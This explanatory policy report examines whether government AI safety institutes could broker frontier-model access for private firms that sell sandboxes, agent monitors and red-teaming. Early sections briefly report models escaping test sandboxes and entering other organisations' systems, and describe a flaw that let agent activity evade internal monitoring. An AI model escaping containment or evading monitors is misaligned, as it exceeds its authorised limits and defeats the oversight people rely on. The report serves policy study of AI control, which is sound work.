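# Government AI safety institutes as brokers of frontier model access for private containment firms

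## What does it mean for a government institute to broker access to frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and control them, and usually run a new model internally before anyone outside can use it. Containment firms are private companies that sell tools or services for keeping AI systems within their authorised limits, or for testing whether they stay there. These firms want to work on the strongest models, including unreleased ones, but usually cannot get access to them.

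The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes that test frontier models, often before release, by agreement with the developers. Brokered access means that a firm gets access to a model because such an institute arranges or hosts that access, or vouches for the firm.

### What containment firms sell

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Containment products are built around the agent or the computers it runs on. One such product is the sandbox, a test system cut off from the internet and the developer's other machines, where an agent can attempt risky tasks without affecting anything outside. Monitoring software checks the record of an agent's actions and raises an alarm or halts the agent when something looks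 wrong. Some firms offer red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately attack a system and report how it failed. Others protect model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Demand for containment products has grown with the number of accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists that case alongside three at Anthropic and one at Meta, in which misconfigured test environments let models reach the internet and enter other organisations' systems.

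A hypothetical twelve-person firm sells monitoring software for AI agents. It has no lawyer on staff, nobody with a security clearance and no history of government contracts. Its customers run agents on models that anyone can buy, and it developed its product on those same models. It wants to test the product on a developer's unreleased model and, if it works, sell it to that developer.

### Why a tool built on public models may not carry over

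The firm tuned its monitor on records of what released models do. A stronger model may take on longer tasks or try approaches that no released model has tried, and the firm's records would then contain no examples of the behaviour that matters most. False alarms could also become more frequent because the new model works differently. The effect depends on the monitor's design. One that checks whether an agent has contacted an unapproved address should still work fairly well, while one that infers an agent's purpose from its written output is more vulnerable to both problems.

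*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on released models can also keep testers from seeing what a model can do, and that query limits may leave them with too little data for a statistically significant result.

Even a government tester has had trouble saying how far results from one model apply to another. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name, the AI Security Institute said one option under consideration was to do most of the testing on "proxy" models that are available earlier and resemble the one due for release. It said that how to define that resemblance and validate the results was an open scientific question.

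A second gap is access to the systems around the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. It found a flaw that made some agent activity much less likely to be reviewed, and described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its systems for outsiders, but Charnock and colleagues note in their work on embedded assessments that the originals change constantly and that an outsider would struggle to verify the copy. The twelve-person firm could therefore assess the model correctly and still miss faults that come from how a developer has connected it to other systems.

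### Why developers refuse outsiders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessment of AI systems still relies on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers grant more access, they generally do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

Developers worry most about theft. Each outside account gives attackers another set of credentials to steal, and deeper access, if stolen, could let them copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. A developer has good reason to suppose that a twelve-person firm protects its network less well than the developer protects its own. Even without stolen credentials, an outsider who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can use them to work out details of its size and architecture.

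People also carry secrets, including undocumented know-how. In their paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several developers may unintentionally pass such knowledge from one to another. The concern is greater for a containment firm, which has a commercial reason to sell to every developer at once. Some other industries use cooling-off periods. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A small vendor could hardly accept an equivalent ban on working for a developer's rivals, since those rivals are its other potential customers.

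Outside testing also exposes developers to legal risk, because a tester who finds a failure may hold a record that a court can demand. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers also have to spend staff time on vetting, managed laptops, supervised rooms and contract negotiation, and outside testing tends to happen just before a release, when deadlines are tight.

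In both papers, Charnock and colleagues conclude that non-disclosure agreements, logging, restricted permissions and similar safeguards can deal with most of these risks. That seems plausible for the evaluators they have in mind, who give a developer independent evidence to show regulators and the public. A vendor testing its own product offers the developer less. The vendor may end up with a better tool to sell, but the developer could build its own without giving outsiders access.

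### The levels of access

An access level is how much of a model an outsider can use. In their January 2026 taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access (prompting the model and reading its output), grey-box access (limited use of its internals) and white-box access (full use of them). They combine each with a given amount of background information to form three levels, AL1 to AL3. A finer division is more useful for a containment firm, because differences within black-box access matter a lot to someone building a monitor.

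| Access level | What the outsider can do | What a containment firm could do with it | Place in the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Query the released model with its safeguards on | Build a first version and test it on ordinary agent work | No access before release |
| Safeguards reduced | Query a version that lacks refusal training, or switch off its filters | Test a sandbox or monitor against a model that does not decline risky tasks | Black-box, AL1 |
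| Reasoning traces | Read the working that the model writes out before it acts | Measure how much a monitor gains from the reasoning as well as the actions | Black-box, AL1 |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the outsider's own data | Make test versions with known faults and count how many the tool catches | Grey-box, AL2 |
| Internal workings | Read, and at the deepest change, the numerical signals inside the model | Build detectors that use those signals instead of text | Partly grey-box; in full white-box, AL3 |
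| Inside the developer's systems | Work with live infrastructure, logs and staff | Run the tool on real agent traffic, under real permissions | Beyond the three levels |

Not every product needs every level of access. A firm that protects weights learns little from questioning a model. It needs to see the storage and networks that hold the weights, so it needs the access in the bottom row from the start. A sandbox maker gets most of what it needs from a strong model with its safeguards reduced. The twelve-person monitoring firm would gain most from reasoning traces and fine-tuning, and would need access to the developer's live systems only for a final trial.

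The taxonomy identified no outside evaluator that had piloted full white-box access on a closed model, but it relied on public documents, so private arrangements may have gone further. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for a middle option, in which an outsider can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. Developers have most reason to fear an outsider possessing a model's internals, and this arrangement allows use without possession.

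The arrangement in the last row has a short history. After METR's visit to Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. Both developers brought in evaluators to look for faults. A firm that wants to install its own software is asking for more, because the software would stay connected to the developer's agents after the visit ended.

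Short access periods limit all of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI copes by designing, reviewing and approving its experiments before a model arrives. This works for fixed tests but poorly for product development, because engineers need to find a fault, repair it and try again on the same model.

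### The two institutes

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, for autonomous behaviour, for effects on society and for weaknesses in safeguards, but it has no direct regulatory powers. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article of September 2026, put its annual budget at about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced a further £120 million in October.

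CAISI also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it the AI industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. Estimates of the gap with Britain vary. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while an Associated Press report in November put the US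 budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

That report, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also says that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers and the bill in Congress that would give it a legal basis date from when it was called CAISI.

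### Three forms of brokering

An institute could help a firm get access to a frontier model by hiring the firm, passing access on to it or vouching for it. These arrangements differ in whose work the firm does and who grants the access.

Under a hiring arrangement, the institute pays the firm to work on models the institute can already access. The twelve-person firm might help UK AISI measure how well monitors work on a new agent. The institute would set the question and control the equipment. The firm would gain a fee and some experience but might have no right to use what it learned in its own product. Its staff would also have to follow the institute's secrecy rules. UK AISI limits access even for its own employees to a named list, on a need-to-know basis, and uses code names for developers and for each pre-release test.

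When an institute passes access on, the firm uses it for its own purposes. The firm brings its monitor to the institute, or connects through the institute's systems, and tunes the product on a frontier model for later sale. This form of brokering would help the firm most, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with the developer's worries, because the developer opened its model for government testing and a vendor is using it commercially.

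The firm would also depend on the institute for as long as it needed the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines this kind of dependence in joint testing exercises between countries. Kenya got its access through an exercise on AI agents, and the public record does not include the duration or renewal terms. The paper recommends giving each participant direct access and computing power under written terms that last several years. A firm would want the same, because it has to retune its monitor whenever the model changes.

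When an institute vouches for a firm, it checks the firm's competence and security and tells the developer what it found. The developer then decides whether to sign a contract with the firm, and the institute does not handle the connection. CAISI may have a basis for vouching in the Commerce Department's list of its tasks. The list, as reproduced by SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, includes voluntary agreements with private-sector AI "developers and evaluators". However, an evaluator is not quite the same as a vendor, and the wording does not require a developer to give access to either.

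An institute's recommendation helps a firm only to the extent that the developer respects the institute, and there is little public evidence on how much developers do. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, counted 179 significant-risk findings by government institutes and other outside evaluators. For 154 of them, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. Developers may have fixed some of those problems without saying so. But if they do not feel bound to answer an institute's findings about their own models, the twelve-person firm cannot assume that an institute's recommendation would get it a contract.

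## What access do the institutes hold, and can they pass it on?

Both institutes test unreleased models that developers agree to supply, and neither can compel a developer to supply one. A containment firm that got access to a model through an institute would therefore depend on an agreement it had not signed and probably could not read.

### The US agreements

CAISI signed its first formal agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. They were separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute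 planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

A memorandum of understanding states what the parties intend to do and usually does not bind them as a contract would. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the memoranda with SB-1047, a California AI bill then awaiting the governor's decision. A company could leave a voluntary memorandum without penalty, whereas the bill would have penalized companies that violated it.

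In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their terms, which NIST said reflected the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. With the new agreements, all five major US developers were giving CAISI early access, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

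Besides pre-release tests, often on versions with reduced safeguards, the agreements let CAISI assess models after release and carry out other research. They also support testing in classified environments, which appears to go beyond the tasks the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists leading unclassified evaluations among those tasks. If more of the testing moves into classified settings, fewer private firms will be able to take part, because some, like the twelve-person monitoring firm, have nobody with a clearance.

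### Who can take part in CAISI's tests

In the May announcement, NIST said that "evaluators from across government" may take part in evaluations. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of November 2024: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. Members contribute expertise and technical infrastructure, and work together on risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

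CAISI can therefore involve people from outside its own staff, but the announcements describe them all as part of the government. The national laboratories are a partial exception, because the Energy Department owns them but pays contractors, including universities and private companies, to run nearly all of them. A laboratory scientist who helped CAISI test a model could be on a contractor's payroll. That scientist would still be doing the government's work, whereas the twelve-person firm wants to improve a product for sale.

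Neither NIST's May announcement nor Microsoft's own account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, mentions suppliers or private evaluators. Microsoft said it would work with CAISI and NIST on adversarial assessments, which look for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways a system can fail. Together they would develop shared datasets, frameworks and workflows. Microsoft said the expertise it needed lay with the two institutes "and the government agencies they work with".

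These announcements summarise the agreements without giving their clauses, so the actual terms could be looser or stricter. The agreements could plausibly let contractors work under CAISI's direction, because government agencies often hire outside technical staff. Letting a vendor develop its own product on an unreleased model would be a much larger concession, and a developer would have little reason to make it in an agreement about government testing.

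CAISI has at least brought an outside organisation's software into its research. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing on data held by different organisations. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party share work, but the laboratory does not pay that party. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), CAISI and OpenMined will study how to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test itself has to stay confidential.

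NIST did not say that OpenMined's staff would see any frontier model, and such software is meant to make that unnecessary. The twelve-person firm could benefit from a similar setup, in which its monitor runs alongside a model that its engineers cannot see. They would learn how often the monitor raised an alarm. But to find out why it missed something, they would need to read what the agent had done, and a system designed to keep the model confidential might not let them.

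### What UK AISI has

UK AISI, which has no direct regulatory powers, also relies on developers' consent. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", but did not claim a right to the models.

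Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI, announced alongside the one with CAISI, covers ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive situations. The work on safeguards is closest to what containment firms do. UK AISI might reasonably want to try several commercial monitors for this work, but Microsoft did not say whether the institute could share access with the firms that supply them.

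### How Britain lost access and got it back

An institute can lose access to a developer's new models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. It had given US testing bodies access but declined to submit the model to UK AISI. ITPro reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told Byrne that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, though OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

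The problem soon affected OpenAI's models too. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in an article carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

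It is unclear how long the White House had been making such requests. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if US authorities had already finished their own review. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at Washington's request, while Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation.

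On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. US developers could again give UK AISI early access without conflicting with the administration, according to Reuters' account of the story, carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" for the institute. LBC attributed the change to his lobbying. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

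When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the agreement was, he said he was "very confident" that UK AISI could test the latest generation of models. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. The reversal removed the US government's objection but did not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to send the institute anything.

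About six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech. If the twelve-person firm had been using UK AISI's access to develop its monitor, it might have had to stop work for much of that time. It would have had no agreement of its own with Anthropic or OpenAI, and no part in the talks between London and Washington.

The US government can also restrict access to a model directly. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) traces the decision to another company's discovery of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. That company alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. An arrangement with either institute would not have protected a firm from such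 an order.

### CAISI's weakness as a broker

CAISI has few resources of its own, though a US firm might expect it to be a safer choice because the White House's September request put US testing first. Sexton puts its annual budget at $15 million, rather than the $10 million that the Associated Press reported, and argues that it needs at least $100 million. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and an early draft of a US House bill also proposed that figure.

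In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that CAISI had fewer technical staff and less computing power for rigorous testing than the large technology companies, though the May agreements might bring it more resources. If CAISI hosted vendors, it would have to take staff time and computing power away from its own evaluations. Someone would have to check each vendor's software, supervise its staff and pay for the thousands of agent runs that a proper test of a monitor might need.

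CAISI's legal position is also weak. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that CAISI had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. In August, Sexton was still calling on Congress to authorise the centre. He also pointed out that developers could leave the voluntary system at any time. CAISI therefore cannot promise a firm several years of access with much confidence, because a developer could withdraw or a later administration could reorganise the centre.

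The White House restricted CAISI's public work in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article that cites people familiar with the matter. These people said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which deals with models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The same sources said the White House also told CAISI to remove its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

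The November Associated Press report supports part of this account. It says that the centre had stopped publishing and that Congress began asking why in August. The Journal's report of an instruction to remove the May announcement relies on unnamed sources.

CAISI was still evaluating models internally, according to the Journal's sources, so it had kept its access. But the limits make CAISI less useful to a containment firm. A published assessment showing that the firm's monitor worked on a frontier model could help persuade developers and other customers, whereas CAISI could share a confidential one only with the people it was allowed to tell.

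CAISI may also have less say over future testing. The Journal reported that a White House national-security memo mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group tasks that CAISI already handled. OpenAI, however, asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities.

Firms cannot easily check what role the new system gives to CAISI or to private companies. The White House announced the completed framework on 3 August without releasing the document, its testing measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The non-profit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement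 in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

According to the Associated Press, some people expect CAISI's informal reporting to the White House to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, while others fear that officials will alter or play down its findings to suit the technology industry. More money would make it easier for CAISI to host firms, but political influence over its findings would make its recommendation of a firm less convincing to customers, even if developers paid more attention to that recommendation.

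### Can an institute pass on its access?

An institute that holds a model with a developer's permission can give a firm only the access that permission covers. The published accounts describe permission for government testing and for research, but do not mention letting a vendor develop a product for sale. Unless the full terms go further, the twelve-person firm would need the developer's consent as well as CAISI's or UK AISI's.

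Testing containment tools could count as research. The 2024 memoranda covered ways to reduce risks, and Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI covers the effectiveness of safeguards. An institute could compare how well several monitors, including a private firm's product, catch harmful actions by a new model. If the institute's own staff installed the software and ran the tests, the firm's engineers would not need to use the model.

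That test seems to fit the published purposes, but its value to the firm would depend on which results the institute could share. An overall detection rate would show whether the monitor worked. To improve the monitor, the engineers would need records of the harmful actions it missed, and those records would reveal how an unreleased model behaves. The institute could share them only if the confidentiality terms allowed it.

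Even if an institute's agreement with a developer could be read to allow vendor access, the institute would have good reason to read it cautiously, because sharing access would risk its own testing for one company's benefit. A developer that objected could delay or withhold its next model without having to win a legal argument. UK AISI, for example, had no way to force Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1.

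Developers could agree to broader terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have already renegotiated theirs once, and NIST says the current agreements are flexible enough to allow a quick response to advances in AI. A new clause might let approved vendors work on an institute's computers under its staff's supervision. This would ease a developer's concern about the security of a small firm's network. But the developer would probably want a say in which vendors to admit, so the firm would still have to persuade the company that had refused it access.

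A law could require developers to allow government testing, as Sexton proposes for models due for public release. This would not automatically help a containment firm, because the law would have to provide separately for a duty to let a private company develop a product on the model.

An institute therefore cannot pass its access on to a containment firm unless the developer specifically agrees. It can still hire the firm if its agreement with the developer allows contractors to work under the institute's direction. It is unclear from public accounts whether the agreements with CAISI and UK AISI allow this. Even if they do, the firm would be working on the institute's questions and not on its own product.

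Vouching is the only form of brokering to which the argument does not apply, because the institute shares nothing it received from the developer. The institute could assess the firm's security and test the firm's monitor on public models, then give the developer its opinion. If the developer then signed its own contract with the firm, that contract could continue even after the institute lost access to the developer's models.

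An institute's recommendation would not overcome a developer's refusal to deal with foreign organisations. In September 2026, UK AISI could not use Mythos 5.1, and a British containment firm with its full support could not have used it either.

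## What came of Scale AI's selection as an outside evaluator for the US institute?

In February 2025 the US institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, gave Scale AI a formal role in testing frontier models. Scale AI is a private San Francisco company that mainly supplies AI developers with training data. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described it as the first third-party evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model and is neither its developer nor a government agency. The agreement is a close US precedent for an institute vouching for a firm.

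### The plan of February 2025

Under the plan, the institute and Scale AI's research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), would write the tests together. A developer of any size could choose to have Scale test its model, and would decide whether to share the results with any government. Scale said a developer could test once and share the results with a network of safety institutes in ten countries. The US institute would use the data it received to inform standards and policy.

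Scale compared the tests to college readiness exams and mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as subjects, none of which covers containment. A high coding score may suggest that an agent could do more damage if it escaped, but it does not show whether a sandbox would hold the agent or a monitor would detect the escape.

Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and probably too slow to meet demand. Its offer mattered most to developers that the institute was not already testing. Scale did not claim to share the institute's access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the plan, it could test a model only if the developer volunteered.

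Scale promised more details for interested companies "in the coming weeks". There appears to be no public record of those details, or of any developer taking up the offer.

### How Scale got the role

FedScoop wrote that the institute had "selected" Scale, but neither FedScoop nor Scale mentioned an open competition. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, later said the idea came out of the company's dealings with the then-new institute, which suggests direct talks. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the FedScoop article that carried his account, also identifies the agreement as a CRADA, the unpaid form of agreement that CAISI later used with OpenMined. The institute therefore presumably paid Scale nothing for this work. Whether Scale contributed any money is not public.

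Scale was well placed for such talks. It had joined the institute's consortium, AISIC, and in 2024 the Defense Department had given it a one-year contract to develop a way to test large language models. SEAL had worked on a test of dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, and on another that put web-browsing agents under stress. By June 2025, Scale's lead for safety and evaluations was Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute.

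NIST published a notice of the OpenMined agreement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, but no equivalent notice for Scale appears to exist. The public description of the 2025 plan therefore comes from Scale and from FedScoop's report on Scale's release. The institute might have described its commitment more narrowly than Scale did, and a developer weighing the authorisation had no official text to consult.

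### Meta's stake

Four months after the announcement, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), Meta's shares are non-voting and the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Meta trains its own large models, so it now owned almost half of a company that was offering to test its competitors' models.

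Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to cut ties. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, at first indicated that the company would keep working with Scale, but within days it was phasing that work out. Fortune (2025) later reported concern that Meta might see its rivals' development work. An OpenAI spokesperson, however, said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that the relationship had been winding down for six to twelve months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Winds Down Involvement With Scale AI*. The Meta deal may therefore have had less to do with OpenAI's departure than the timing suggests.

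Scale's general counsel responded that Meta would get no special access and no confidential information from other clients, Storyboard18 reported. That may have been true, but a developer had no easy way to check.

These disputes concerned training data, and neither Google nor OpenAI publicly refused to let Scale test a model. But the concern also applies to testing, because a pre-release test reveals what a developer's next model can do and where its safeguards fail, whereas a data order may hint at what the developer is trying to improve. Meta's lack of votes limits its control over Scale, but Meta still has an interest in that information.

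The harm to Scale would depend on the kind of test. In the podcast interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight said that an evaluator using a developer's ordinary interface learns nothing about the model that a user could not. Scale could therefore keep testing most public models whatever its former customers thought of Meta. Testing before release usually requires confidentiality agreements, so Scale needed those customers' trust to test unreleased models, which are the ones containment firms most want to reach.

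### Scale's case for outside evaluators

Scale kept working with governments after the Meta deal, signing a memorandum of understanding with Korea's AI Safety Institute on 28 October 2025. They agreed to share data, jointly attack models to find weaknesses, and write new benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models). They also agreed to work on safety standards and on implementing Korea's AI Basic Act. Scale AI (2025) did not mention access to any developer's unreleased models. Knight had said a few months earlier that the Act would make the Korean institute responsible for evaluating models, though not for enforcement. If developers have to supply models for those evaluations, Scale might be well placed to help, but it has not described any right to do so.

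In May 2026 Scale proposed a more ambitious scheme for the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI had just released models with strong hacking abilities, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and each developer had decided who would get early access. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argued that private companies should not decide who gets time to prepare. It said that developers control what outsiders test, how they test it and what anyone discloses, so the government may never learn what it needs to know. It also said that laboratory tests miss weaknesses that real attackers find.

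Its proposed remedy differs from its own plan of the year before.

| Question | Plan of February 2025 | Proposal of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the subjects? | Scale named likely subjects, such as mathematics and coding | The government, starting with the highest risks |
| Who writes the tests? | The institute and Scale together | Outside evaluators, with help from government experts |
| Who runs them? | Scale | Outside evaluators |
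| How does a model reach the evaluator? | The developer volunteers it | Developers sign agreements for access before release |
| Who gets the results? | The developer, and the institutes if it agrees | The government, with findings for the developer too |

The proposal corrects a weakness in the plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly argues that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Scale would have been such a vendor under the 2025 plan, and a developer could have kept a bad result from the institute.

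Scale is less convincing on how evaluators would get access to the models. It wrote that the scheme could start immediately, without new laws or agencies, because several developers already had access agreements with CAISI. But those agreements provide for government evaluators, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), so developers would also have to agree to admit private companies. Scale also wrote that a systematic approach "should be required", but it is hard to see who could require it without a new law. The scheme would also cover Chinese models. Scale accepted that Chinese laboratories would not volunteer them, so evaluators would have to work quickly after release.

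Scale had money at stake in this argument. On the day it published the essay, Scale AI and Carahsoft's *Scale AI GenAI Platform and Advanced Test & Evaluation Capabilities Now Available* (2026) announced that federal agencies could buy Scale's testing services through a General Services Administration schedule, a government catalogue with pre-negotiated prices. Scale and Carahsoft, which resells technology to public bodies, said the listing would shorten purchases from months to weeks. An agency can now pay Scale for the kind of work that the CRADA covers without payment, but the purchase would not include a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

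### The first published benchmark

Scale's partnership with the institute, by then called CAISSI, produced its first benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026, more than 20 months after the announcement. Scale had asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals. Experts compiled them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, but these are realistic questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. For instance, a question about synthesising a protein may describe a process that would also make something dangerous. The researchers wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model's answers and whether the model would recognise the risk.

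Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models. They generally answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

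For a containment firm, this last result is a reason not to rely on a model's own judgement of risk as a safeguard. It reveals little about containment itself, because DualChem measures answers to questions, not what an agent does with tools. Knight had told Frazier in 2025 that she expected much more work on agents, including monitoring their reasoning and actions, building virtual environments to test them in, and setting thresholds for calling in a human. The twelve-person firm works on these problems. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could repeat the process in any area the government cared about, so a benchmark for monitors is possible, but neither partner has announced one.

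Fenkell also stressed that the questions had to be new to the models, since a widely distributed test can end up in developers' training data. Because the questions are private, outside researchers cannot easily check Scale's figures. Developers can still record questions that arrive through their interfaces, so Scale's leaderboard rules limit entries from developers that may already have seen the prompts. If Scale tested the 30 models through these interfaces, some developers could now have the questions. An institute could avoid this problem by running a private test on a copy of the model it controls, if the developer agreed to supply one.

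FedScoop did not report whether any of the 30 models were unreleased or whether their developers had volunteered them. Fenkell said he could not share details of other work with the institute, so Scale may have done more under the agreement than the public record shows.

The partnership has outlasted two changes to the institute's name and much disruption. Two weeks before DualChem appeared, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Despite the halt to the centre's own research publications, NIST has released guidance on AI incidents under the centre's new name, and Scale has published a joint benchmark. A containment firm with a similar agreement might also be able to publish results that the institute would not release, if the agreement allowed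 it.

### Approval without access

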